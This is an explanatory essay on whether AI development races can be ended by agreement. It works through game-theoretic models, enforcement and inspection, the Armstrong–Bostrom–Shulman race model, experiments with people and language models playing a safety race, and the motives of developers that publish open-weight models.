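# Can an AI race be ended by agreement when the developers want different things?

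## What it means to negotiate a race away

In an AI race, companies or governments speed up their work on artificial intelligence because they expect rivals to reach an important goal first. That goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing to AGI if the wish to get there before others mainly drives its decisions about advanced AI. Racers tend to sacrifice some safety for speed, which is why many researchers would like an agreement to slow down.

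Suppose one company wants to build AGI before anyone else. Another publishes its models with open weights, so that anybody can download, run and alter them, and earns its money from services it sells around them. The AGI company could promise to delay its next training run until outside testers have looked at the plans. The open company could promise to wait some months before it publishes a model above a given strength. Each company would give something up by keeping its promise, and neither can see much of what happens in the other's data centres. So both companies need to like the terms, and each also needs a reason to keep its promise when it would gain by breaking it.

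### The same prize, or different prizes

An endpoint is the result that a developer or state is trying to reach. When people say that AI developers have different endpoints, they may be describing either of two situations, and the distinction is important.

Rivals may want the same prize for different uses. Two governments both want AGI first, say, and each thinks it would be bad, perhaps terrible, if the other got it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this fear among the assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, so a country's security depends on who that is. Disagreement about uses sharpens a race of this kind. If the rival would do roughly what the loser would have done with AGI, coming second is a disappointment. If the rival would turn it against the loser, coming second is a disaster, and a developer will accept more risk to avoid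 it. (Formal models of AI races call the strength of this aversion enmity.)

Rivals may also want different prizes. The open company needs people to use its models, and it doesn't have to be first at anything to get that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark in a footnote that a race has a clearly defined goal state, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. By that standard, the AGI company and the open company aren't racing each other, though each may be racing somebody else. The extreme case is what Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, calls harmony: each party follows its own interest without considering the others, and this happens to help the others get what they want, so they don't need a treaty.

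Companies that want different prizes will probably still harm each other, though. A published model gives every follower a better starting point, which shrinks the lead that the AGI company is trying to protect. A stronger closed model can take paying customers from the open company. The two companies can bargain over these side effects through release dates, prices, and which models to publish at all. A difference in prizes may therefore remove the race, or it may only mean that the companies negotiate over who bears the damage instead of who wins.

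### Four games

Game theorists write such situations as tables. In the tables below, A and B each make one choice, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. Higher numbers are better. Only the order of the numbers matters, except where they are used in arithmetic.

The prisoner's dilemma is the game that most people have in mind when they call a race inevitable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to set out the pro-racing view before they attack it:

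| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing (4 against 3 if B restrains, 2 against 0 if B races), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 3 each. Joint racing is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A bare promise doesn't help, because a party that fully believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. To work, an agreement has to change the payoffs. A penalty worth more than 1 for racing against a restrained partner would be enough, and so might the prospect of many further rounds, in which a party that cheats now loses its partner's restraint later.

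Swap the two highest payoffs and the result is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer may prefer joint restraint to winning alone because winning may be dangerous for the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues this about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all cognitive work, because the state that builds it first might lose control of it or provoke a war on the way. The trust dilemma has two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. Both sides prefer restraint, but doubt about the other side can keep them from it. Suppose restraint is worth 4 to A if B also restrains and 0 if B races, while racing is worth 3 and 2 in those cases. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average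 and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better only when p is above two thirds. If A also expects B to misuse a victory, so that losing to B counts as −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises to six sevenths, about 86 per cent. Conflict over how superintelligence would be used can therefore restart a race even when neither side wants to cheat.

In a trust dilemma, an agreement has to give each side confidence that the other will hold back, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish two ways to do this. A commitment device changes the payoffs of the party making the commitment, for instance by putting its reputation at risk. They doubt that any such device can be strong enough to restrain a state that believes its survival is in question. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing, without changing the payoffs. That can be enough, because neither side wants to race if the other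 holds back, and both know that a visible breach would start the race they fear.

The border between these two games is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma above and lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, to reflect the risk of catastrophe. It's still a prisoner's dilemma. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring domination after all, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is right, but only just. Against a restrained rival, racing now does exactly as well as restraint, and against a racing rival it still does better, so a nervous player would race anyway. Some further cost to winning alone, even a small one, would turn the game into a true trust dilemma. (Which of the two games the United States and China are playing is a matter of dispute.)

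Sometimes both parties want a deal and disagree about the terms. The game for this is Bach or Stravinsky, after two friends who want to go to a concert together and prefer different composers. Here A could be the AGI company, which would like any agreement to rest on a delay before models are published, and B the open company, which would rather have a cap on the size of training runs:

| | B backs a publishing delay | B backs a training cap |
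|---|---|---|
| **A backs a publishing delay** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs a training cap** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Once the parties have settled on one, whoever deviates alone gets 0, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned political scientists against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, since some problems have very different properties. The difficulty in Bach or Stravinsky is agreeing on one set of terms in the first place. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the game to AI developers who want their systems to avoid costly conflict with one another. If one developer visibly commits first, the other does best to follow. If they choose at the same time, they may choose different terms, and if they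 meet repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out for the terms it prefers.

In the last game, deadlock, at least one party prefers the race to any joint restraint:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 3, 1 |

B would gladly sign a treaty, but A has no reason to, because it gets 3 from a race and only 2 from a treaty. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that one such party is enough to make talk of cooperation empty. He advises people who study conflicts to suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to act on a common interest. He takes this caution from Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, which argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of the conflicts they have been used to explain. The caution also applies to AI,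 since a developer that keeps racing may be trapped, or it may prefer the race because it likes its chances of winning.

An agreement can't end a deadlock unless something changes what the unwilling party stands to gain. One option is a side payment, where one party gives another something of value for agreeing, such as money, access to chips, or a concession on an unrelated matter. In the table, joint restraint leaves A 1 worse off than racing and B 2 better off. If the payoffs behave like money, B can pay A 1.5 for as long as both restrain. A then gets 3.5 and B gets 1.5, so both do better than they would by racing. But A could still get 4 by racing while B holds back, so the payment has turned the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, and someone still has to verify that A is holding back. If B gained less from joint restraint than A lost, no payment could make both better off than racing.

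A deadlock can also end when the parties look further ahead. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives two players 2 each for a round of unsafe development and only 1 each for a round of safe development. Each round on its own is a deadlock, but over a whole race, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 each, and two who never do expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the chance of losing everything. Joint safety is better for both once p exceeds about 13 per cent, even though the unsafe choice stays tempting in every round. Credible evidence about the danger might therefore do as much as a payment to change a deadlocked developer's preference.

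Two developers may face different games on different questions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on game theory, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard-setting with coordination games such as Bach or Stravinsky. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) doubts that a single small payoff table can represent a negotiation. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states must first bargain over the terms, much as in Bach or Stravinsky, and then enforce them, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his model, parties who care a lot about the future find a deal easier to enforce, but they also have more to gain from better terms, so they hold out longer before signing.

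### Who makes the parties keep their word

A court decides whether somebody broke an ordinary contract and what the breach costs, and the state enforces the judgment. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements with no outside enforcer, in which the parties judge for themselves whether a violation has happened and the injured party can only respond by ending the agreement. Each party therefore weighs what it would gain from a breach against the future benefits it would lose once the other found out.

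States rely almost entirely on agreements of this kind. Oye explains that they can't guarantee their promises because no authority stands above them and they cannot hand final control of their conduct to one. This is slightly overstated, since some treaties do provide for binding arbitration or international courts, and *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* argues that the best mix of self-enforcement and outside enforcement varies with the agreement. Still, no court could compel a great power to switch off a data centre. Two companies in one country have more options. They can sign a contract that a judge will enforce, their government can impose the same limits on both by law, and they can also rely on mutual advantage. Unlike states, however, they are subject to competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree between themselves. Companies in different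 countries may find that no single government can bind them both.

How long a self-enforcing agreement can survive depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment when the other party can act on it. If the lag were zero, cheating would gain nothing. Fearon works out how much lag an agreement can bear. Let a party receive z per unit of time while both keep the deal, a larger amount a while it cheats unnoticed, and a loss of c for ever after the other side responds in kind. Let r be the rate at which the party discounts the future and Δ the lag. Keeping the deal is worth z/r. Cheating brings a for a time Δ and −c from then on. The party keeps the deal if

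rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

and the agreement holds only if this is true of both parties. Some invented numbers give a feel for it. Take a = 2 and c = 1, and an impatient developer with r = 1 per year, for whom a benefit a year away is worth about 37 per cent of the same benefit today. If the two parties share the gains equally (z = 0.5), the deal survives a lag of up to about eight months. If one party gets only a tenth of the gains (z = 0.1), that party will cheat unless its partner can respond within about five and a half months. Lopsided deals need better inspectors.

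According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a voluntary pause between two AI powers lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time can shrink during the pause. Expectations about enforcement also affect the negotiations. Fearon notes that parties who expect every possible deal to fail have no reason to bargain seriously, and may even agree to terms they never intend to keep.

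### Four questions for any proposed deal

What each party wants determines whether they are in a race at all and, if so, which game it resembles. Public statements are weak evidence of what a party wants, because one that prefers racing to a mutual stop, as in a deadlock, may find it useful to sound as if it prefers the mutual stop, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Each party needs to be able to concede something the other values, and it needs enough internal control to deliver it. Oye observes that factions and bureaucracies can stop a government from matching its conduct to a rival's. A chief executive with impatient investors has a similar problem.

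Can the other party see a breach in time? The answer differs sharply for the two companies from the opening. Everyone can see the release of an open model on the day it happens, but nobody can recall the model. A secret training run might go unnoticed for months, but the company could still stop it if someone found out.

Cooperation gets harder as the number of parties grows, so negotiators have a reason to limit how many developers take part. But a developer they leave out keeps building AI and gets closer to the lead each month the signatories hold back.

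## Two developers after the same prize

When two developers want to build AGI first, each has to decide how much safety work it can do without being overtaken by the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this decision. The paper appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models extend it.

### How enmity eats safety

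Each team in the model has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0.

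That leaves the case in which a rival wins and nothing goes wrong. The loser then gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team is as happy with the rival's success as with its own, and at e = 1 it finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph.)

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level. It could also win, by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then expect a payoff of just under s − Δ. Undercutting the leader pays if

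s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without letting the follower overtake it, and in the model the leader chooses exactly that much. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower would have to give up an extra fifth of full safety to draw level. With an enmity of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. The two cases differ only in how the loser views the winner, since the technology and the teams' skills are the same in both.

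Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity appears in the inequality above. If the two teams' enmities differed, a follower that trusted the leader would make the leader safer, even if the leader did not trust the follower at all. This suggests that an agreement should begin by reassuring the follower.

Incompatible aims seem to have entered the formal study of AI races through this one parameter. Armstrong and colleagues discuss it under the heading "Compatible goals" and suggest that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. Later models have kept hostility in some form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium between superpowers, counts it as part of the winner's advantage. Still, a single number can't capture everything two developers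 might disagree about. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, but every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model gets the same payoff of 1 for winning, so the model can't represent a developer that doesn't care about being first.

Enmity can also fall without any developer changing its aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by all developers to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the loser would rather see the money go to good causes than to its rival. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, the developers promise 80 per cent of the prize, and they regard the donations as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's equations, the effective enmity drops from 1 to about 0.24 and the risk of disaster from 80 to 16 per cent. The leader's expected payoff rises from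 0.20 to about 0.71, even though it has promised away most of its prize, because disaster is now much less likely. The follower's rises from 0 to about 0.54.

Both developers should want this deal, and the more dangerous the race, the more they gain from it. Bova and colleagues suggest that it should bind nobody until every competitor has signed, so that no developer gives something up alone. But they also report the worry that the deal may be hard to enforce, because a company with such a windfall may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

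### When it helps to know the rival's strength

In the calculation so far, both teams know who is ahead and by how much. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which neither team knows even that. The last case could arise when a laboratory knows its staff and computers well but has no idea how hard AGI is. In all three cases, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

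The case of complete ignorance is the easiest to solve. The n teams have no reason to act differently, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

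For two teams and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

Ignorance is always safest, but it doesn't always reduce the risk to zero. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 per cent for ignorant teams and 67 per cent in the other two cases.

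Between the other two columns, the better one depends on enmity. Teams that know both capabilities cut their safety when they find that they are nearly level. If they are hostile, that happens over a wide range of leads, and it would have been better if each had known only its own strength. If enmity is only 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety, and a leader that can see its lead will relax. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts corners to beat a close rival that may not exist. (Even at this low enmity, private knowledge becomes safer again once μ is above about 4, because two weak teams are then rarer than two teams that happen to be close.)

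Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and luck plays a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores (capability minus safety, as before), state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

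where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins about 60 per cent of the time if m = 2 and about 98 per cent of the time if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into a race that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness where nobody yet knows which ideas will work, and high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

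Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of victory by more. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. This fits the first row of the table above, which describes the extreme case of a perfectly decisive race between bitter enemies. When luck matters more, states that learn they are level gain less from cutting corners, and the harm from learning this is smaller than the benefit from learning that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. Better information about the rival might have slowed that race.

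This is a slight concern for inspection schemes, because inspectors who report each developer's progress may reveal that the two are nearly level, which is when the models predict the deepest cuts in safety. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage more sharing where enmity and capability are both low and more secrecy where either is high, but they concede that secrecy can hinder trust. An inspection that only checks whether a developer has kept a promise, without revealing its progress, would avoid some of this problem.

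A wide gap doesn't guarantee safety either. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a losing team never releases anything, so only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect safety too, and the race gets more dangerous as the loser's effect grows relative to the winner's. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But a leader that pulls away from a bitter enemy may give it a reason to gamble. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and his co-authors find that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

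More competitors raise the risk in most versions of the model. With public information, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers.

### Developers who copy what works

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best response, whereas evolutionary models assume only that developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) study a population in which some developers always take precautions and others never do. The careless ones move faster, but they lose everything with some probability p.

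Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize at the end is much larger than anything earned on the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it and reach it 1.5 times as fast, but lose it with probability p. The careful pair does better when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, or when p exceeds a third. Carelessness still spreads at somewhat higher risks, because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize and leaves the other almost nothing. For a developer that meets both kinds equally often, being careful is the better choice only when p exceeds about 78 per cent. When p is between 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness therefore spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were careful.

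The range contains two of the games from the previous section. Below about 67 per cent, a developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, it does better by being careful if its rival is careful, as in a trust dilemma, and carelessness spreads only because a developer loses so much if it is careful and its rival is not. Evidence of greater danger could therefore change the agreement developers need from one with penalties to one that mainly reassures them that their rivals will be careful.

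Cimpeanu and colleagues then vary who competes with whom. If developers sit on a regular grid and each competes with its neighbours, very little changes. If a few developers have many connections and most have few, as in many real networks of firms, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common over almost the whole range of risks. They conclude that a regulator could influence an entire industry through a minority of its members. This is somewhat encouraging for negotiators who can't get every developer to take part, but it has little bearing on a race with only two serious contenders.

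### People and language models in the race

Domingos and Han put people into such a race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and told each to act for a company competing with one other for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After each round, they saw what the other had done. The race lasted at least 5 rounds and from then on ended after each round with probability 0.2, so the players never knew which round would be the last. Such a race lasts 9 rounds on average.

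The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or each player won 50 if they tied. Players also earned units in each round: 1 or 2 each when both chose alike, as described earlier, or 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one when they chose differently. The winner, or both players after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

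Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but the rates of unsafe play from the second round on were similar, at 56.4 and 55.8 per cent. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64.0 per cent. This difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the groups differed in nationality (67 of the 97 people in the low-risk group were South African, against 24 of the 105 at 60 per cent), and the difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other traits. People's willingness to gamble, which Domingos and Han measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

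The rules help to explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round race at the 90 per cent level against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. Playing unsafe once wins the race outright with only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so it earns about 99 units on average.

In an analysis that Domingos and Han had not planned, people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the full regression, the odds of someone who had just played safe switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This fits the fear that one developer's carelessness spreads to another, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the planned regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly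 misses significance.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because unsafe players tend to get ahead.

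In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran the same race with seven language models, using 60 players per model (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. Three Gemini models from Google did so more often, from 73 to 83 per cent of the time. The other four models did so less often: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17 per cent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 per cent), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent).

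For five of the models, Pham and colleagues break the rates down by maximum risk, with 20 players at each level. The table compares these rates with the human rates and with the predictions of an evolutionary model that Domingos and Han built for this game. Players in the evolutionary model always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy the rival's last move.

| Rate of unsafe play | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
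|---|---|---|---|
| People (338 players) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The evolutionary model predicts that unsafe play collapses between 60 and 90 per cent, but neither the people nor any AI model in the table comes close to this pattern. Domingos and Han get closer to the human data by adding a lot of random behaviour to their model. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, does respond sharply to risk, choosing unsafe development in essentially every decision at low risk and almost none at high risk. GPT-5.4-nano's rates are closest to the human ones, but its choices depend little on what its rival has just done. Pham and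 colleagues also sorted all the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

The language models' rates of unsafe play probably shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Pham and colleagues told the models in the prompt how much risk their company's executive liked to take, and switching from the most cautious description to the boldest changed the rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It's also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

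The human results have limited relevance to companies. They show that the payoffs of a race can be enough to make most choices unsafe, even among strangers with no ambition to dominate an industry, and that a larger personal risk may do little to change this. Seeing the rival's every move didn't prevent it either, and inspectors of real laboratories could hardly hope for better information. But the players couldn't talk, make promises or punish a breach outside the game, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agreement would have held.

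The stakes were also very different from a company's. The prize was worth £2, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model strikes everyone. A board of directors answers to investors and regulators, and may have years to change its mind. Domingos and Han list the short race, the small number of players and the purely private risk among their study's limits.

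Every player wanted the same 100 units. Unlike a company with open models, a player couldn't earn anything by getting others to build on its technology, so the two sides had nothing to trade except their places in the race.

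## A developer seeking AGI and a developer that publishes its models

A company may publish its models because it wants something other than AGI, or because publishing helps it in the race to AGI. Negotiators would need to know which reason applies. A company that publishes to catch up will judge a pacing deal by its effect on the company's place in the race, while one that earns more when its models are used more will judge the deal by its effect on sales.

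### Publishing as a way to catch up

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat publishing as a move in a race that every developer wants to lead. Each developer has a position, which measures its scientific progress. If it publishes its model, outsiders contribute bug fixes and extensions, and a better reputation helps it recruit, so its position rises by δ. But rivals can study the model and build on it, so each rival's position also rises, by an amount Δ that may differ between rivals. A developer's payoff is its own position minus its best rival's. It therefore publishes if δ is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's position.

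Take three invented developers, A, B and C, at positions 10, 9 and 6, each of which would gain 1 by publishing. C's model is well behind, so it would give each rival only 0.5. B's model would give each rival 2, and A's would give each rival 3. Each row of the table assumes that the other two stay closed:

| | Payoff if it stays closed | Payoff if it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 9 = 1 | 11 − 12 = −1 |
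| B | 9 − 10 = −1 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| C | 6 − 10 = −4 | 7 − 10.5 = −3.5 |

Only C publishes. Mladenovic and colleagues expect this pattern in reality, because a leader who is far ahead learns little from the model of a developer far behind. Being behind isn't enough to make C publish, because C would keep its model closed too if that model were worth 3 to each rival.

A developer can also publish part of what it has, for instance the weights without the training data. Suppose C's release would give B up to 3 and A nothing. C would then go a third of the way to full release, because at that point B draws level with A, and any further openness would lift C's best rival three times as fast as it lifts C. If C could only publish everything or nothing, it would publish nothing.

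C's release in the table moves A from 10 to 10.5, so it speeds up the leader as well. Mladenovic and colleagues count total scientific progress as the social good, but anyone who wants to slow the frontier would count the leader's gain as a harm. Mladenovic and colleagues also claim that total progress is highest when every developer follows the rule above. This appears to be mistaken, because in the example the three positions add up to 27 when all follow the rule, but would add up to 39 if all published.

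Because all three developers want the same thing, they can use it to compensate one another. Suppose A and B each slow down by 0.6 and C keeps its model closed. Their positions are then 9.4, 8.4 and 6. A leads B by 1, the same as it would have after C's release, and C trails A by 3.4 instead of 3.5. No developer is further behind, and the frontier is lower. C could still cheat by publishing its model, which would cut its gap to 2.9, so A and B need to be able to speed up again if they see that happen.

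Because the payoff in this model is a margin, C gains something by finishing a closer third. In a winner-take-all race, C would gain nothing by this and would need another reason to publish, which many companies have.

### Publishing as a business

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that wants licence income and has no interest in being first. It sells the use of its model to a business, which adapts the model for its own customers. The more open the developer is with its weights, documentation and tools, the more cheaply the business can adapt the model, and the more it uses it. But published tools also make it easier for the business to switch when a competitor later offers another model. The developer is protected because the business would lose some of the experience it has built up with the first model if it switched.

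The developer's choice depends on how much that experience is worth. If it is worth little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer go later. If it is worth more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and restricts openness less, because the customer will probably stay anyway.

A promise to delay publication would presumably hurt a developer following the first strategy the most, because that strategy depends on full openness now. It might have very little effect on a developer that already restricts openness. Prices would also change. Xu and colleagues find that a rule requiring full openness can lead a developer to raise its fee so much that customers adapt the model less than before. A rule requiring less openness could also have side effects, which negotiators would miss if they looked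 only at release dates.

Commercial motives for openness are not new. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) cites research on companies that open their software to cut costs or to enter price-sensitive markets. Real developers are harder to classify than those in theoretical models, because several publish some of their AI models while keeping stronger ones closed.

Nvidia is probably the clearest case of a developer with a goal other than AGI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presents its Nemotron models as an open platform and, in NVIDIA's announcement of Nemotron 3, calls open innovation the foundation of AI progress. The company's main business is chips, and The Decoder describes its open models as a way to sell more of them. According to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, Nemotron also gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia as Chinese open models increasingly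 suit other companies' chips. Nvidia doesn't need to beat OpenAI to AGI, and DIGITIMES reports that it uses open models to widen the market instead of confronting such companies directly. But it sells chips to the companies racing to AGI, so a pacing agreement could reduce its chip orders even if nobody asked it to delay a model.

When the French company Mistral released its Mistral 3 models in December 2025, it said that open release strengthens the developer community and makes AI accessible to everyone, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave WIRED a more political reason in August 2026, saying that running open models on domestic infrastructure is one of the few ways European businesses can be sure that nobody cuts off their AI. Mistral has also turned towards smaller models that it tailors to manufacturers and other customers. Yet when it launched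 its first reasoning models, it kept the more powerful one proprietary, according to Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025). By then it had signed sales contracts worth over $100 million.

Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers for running them on its cloud, so it earns more as Qwen spreads. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. But the research organisation Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, competes heavily on price, and PYMNTS reported a further price cut in October 2026. That is compatible with wanting customers, and also with wanting to reach the frontier and needing customers to pay for it. (What the Chinese government wants from open models is a separate question.)

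Meta has changed its policy on publishing model weights more than once. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, partly because it would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. In August it published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the earlier turn away from openness to the poor reception of Llama 4.

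*The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's essay for Meta's August release, rejects the idea that concentrating power is the only safe path. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) objected that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. The essay is also largely about superintelligence, a word it uses 55 times, compared with 16 for "open source", by PPC Land's count. Word counts are weak evidence of anyone's aims, but Meta also has a costly superintelligence team and planned to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Meta looks more like developer C, publishing while it tries to catch up, than like a company with no interest in the race. If so, a deal that restricted Meta's publishing would also have to protect its chance of catching up.

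### What a release costs the AGI developer

How much a release harms a closed developer depends on how far behind the open model is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this for several models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model by this measure, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

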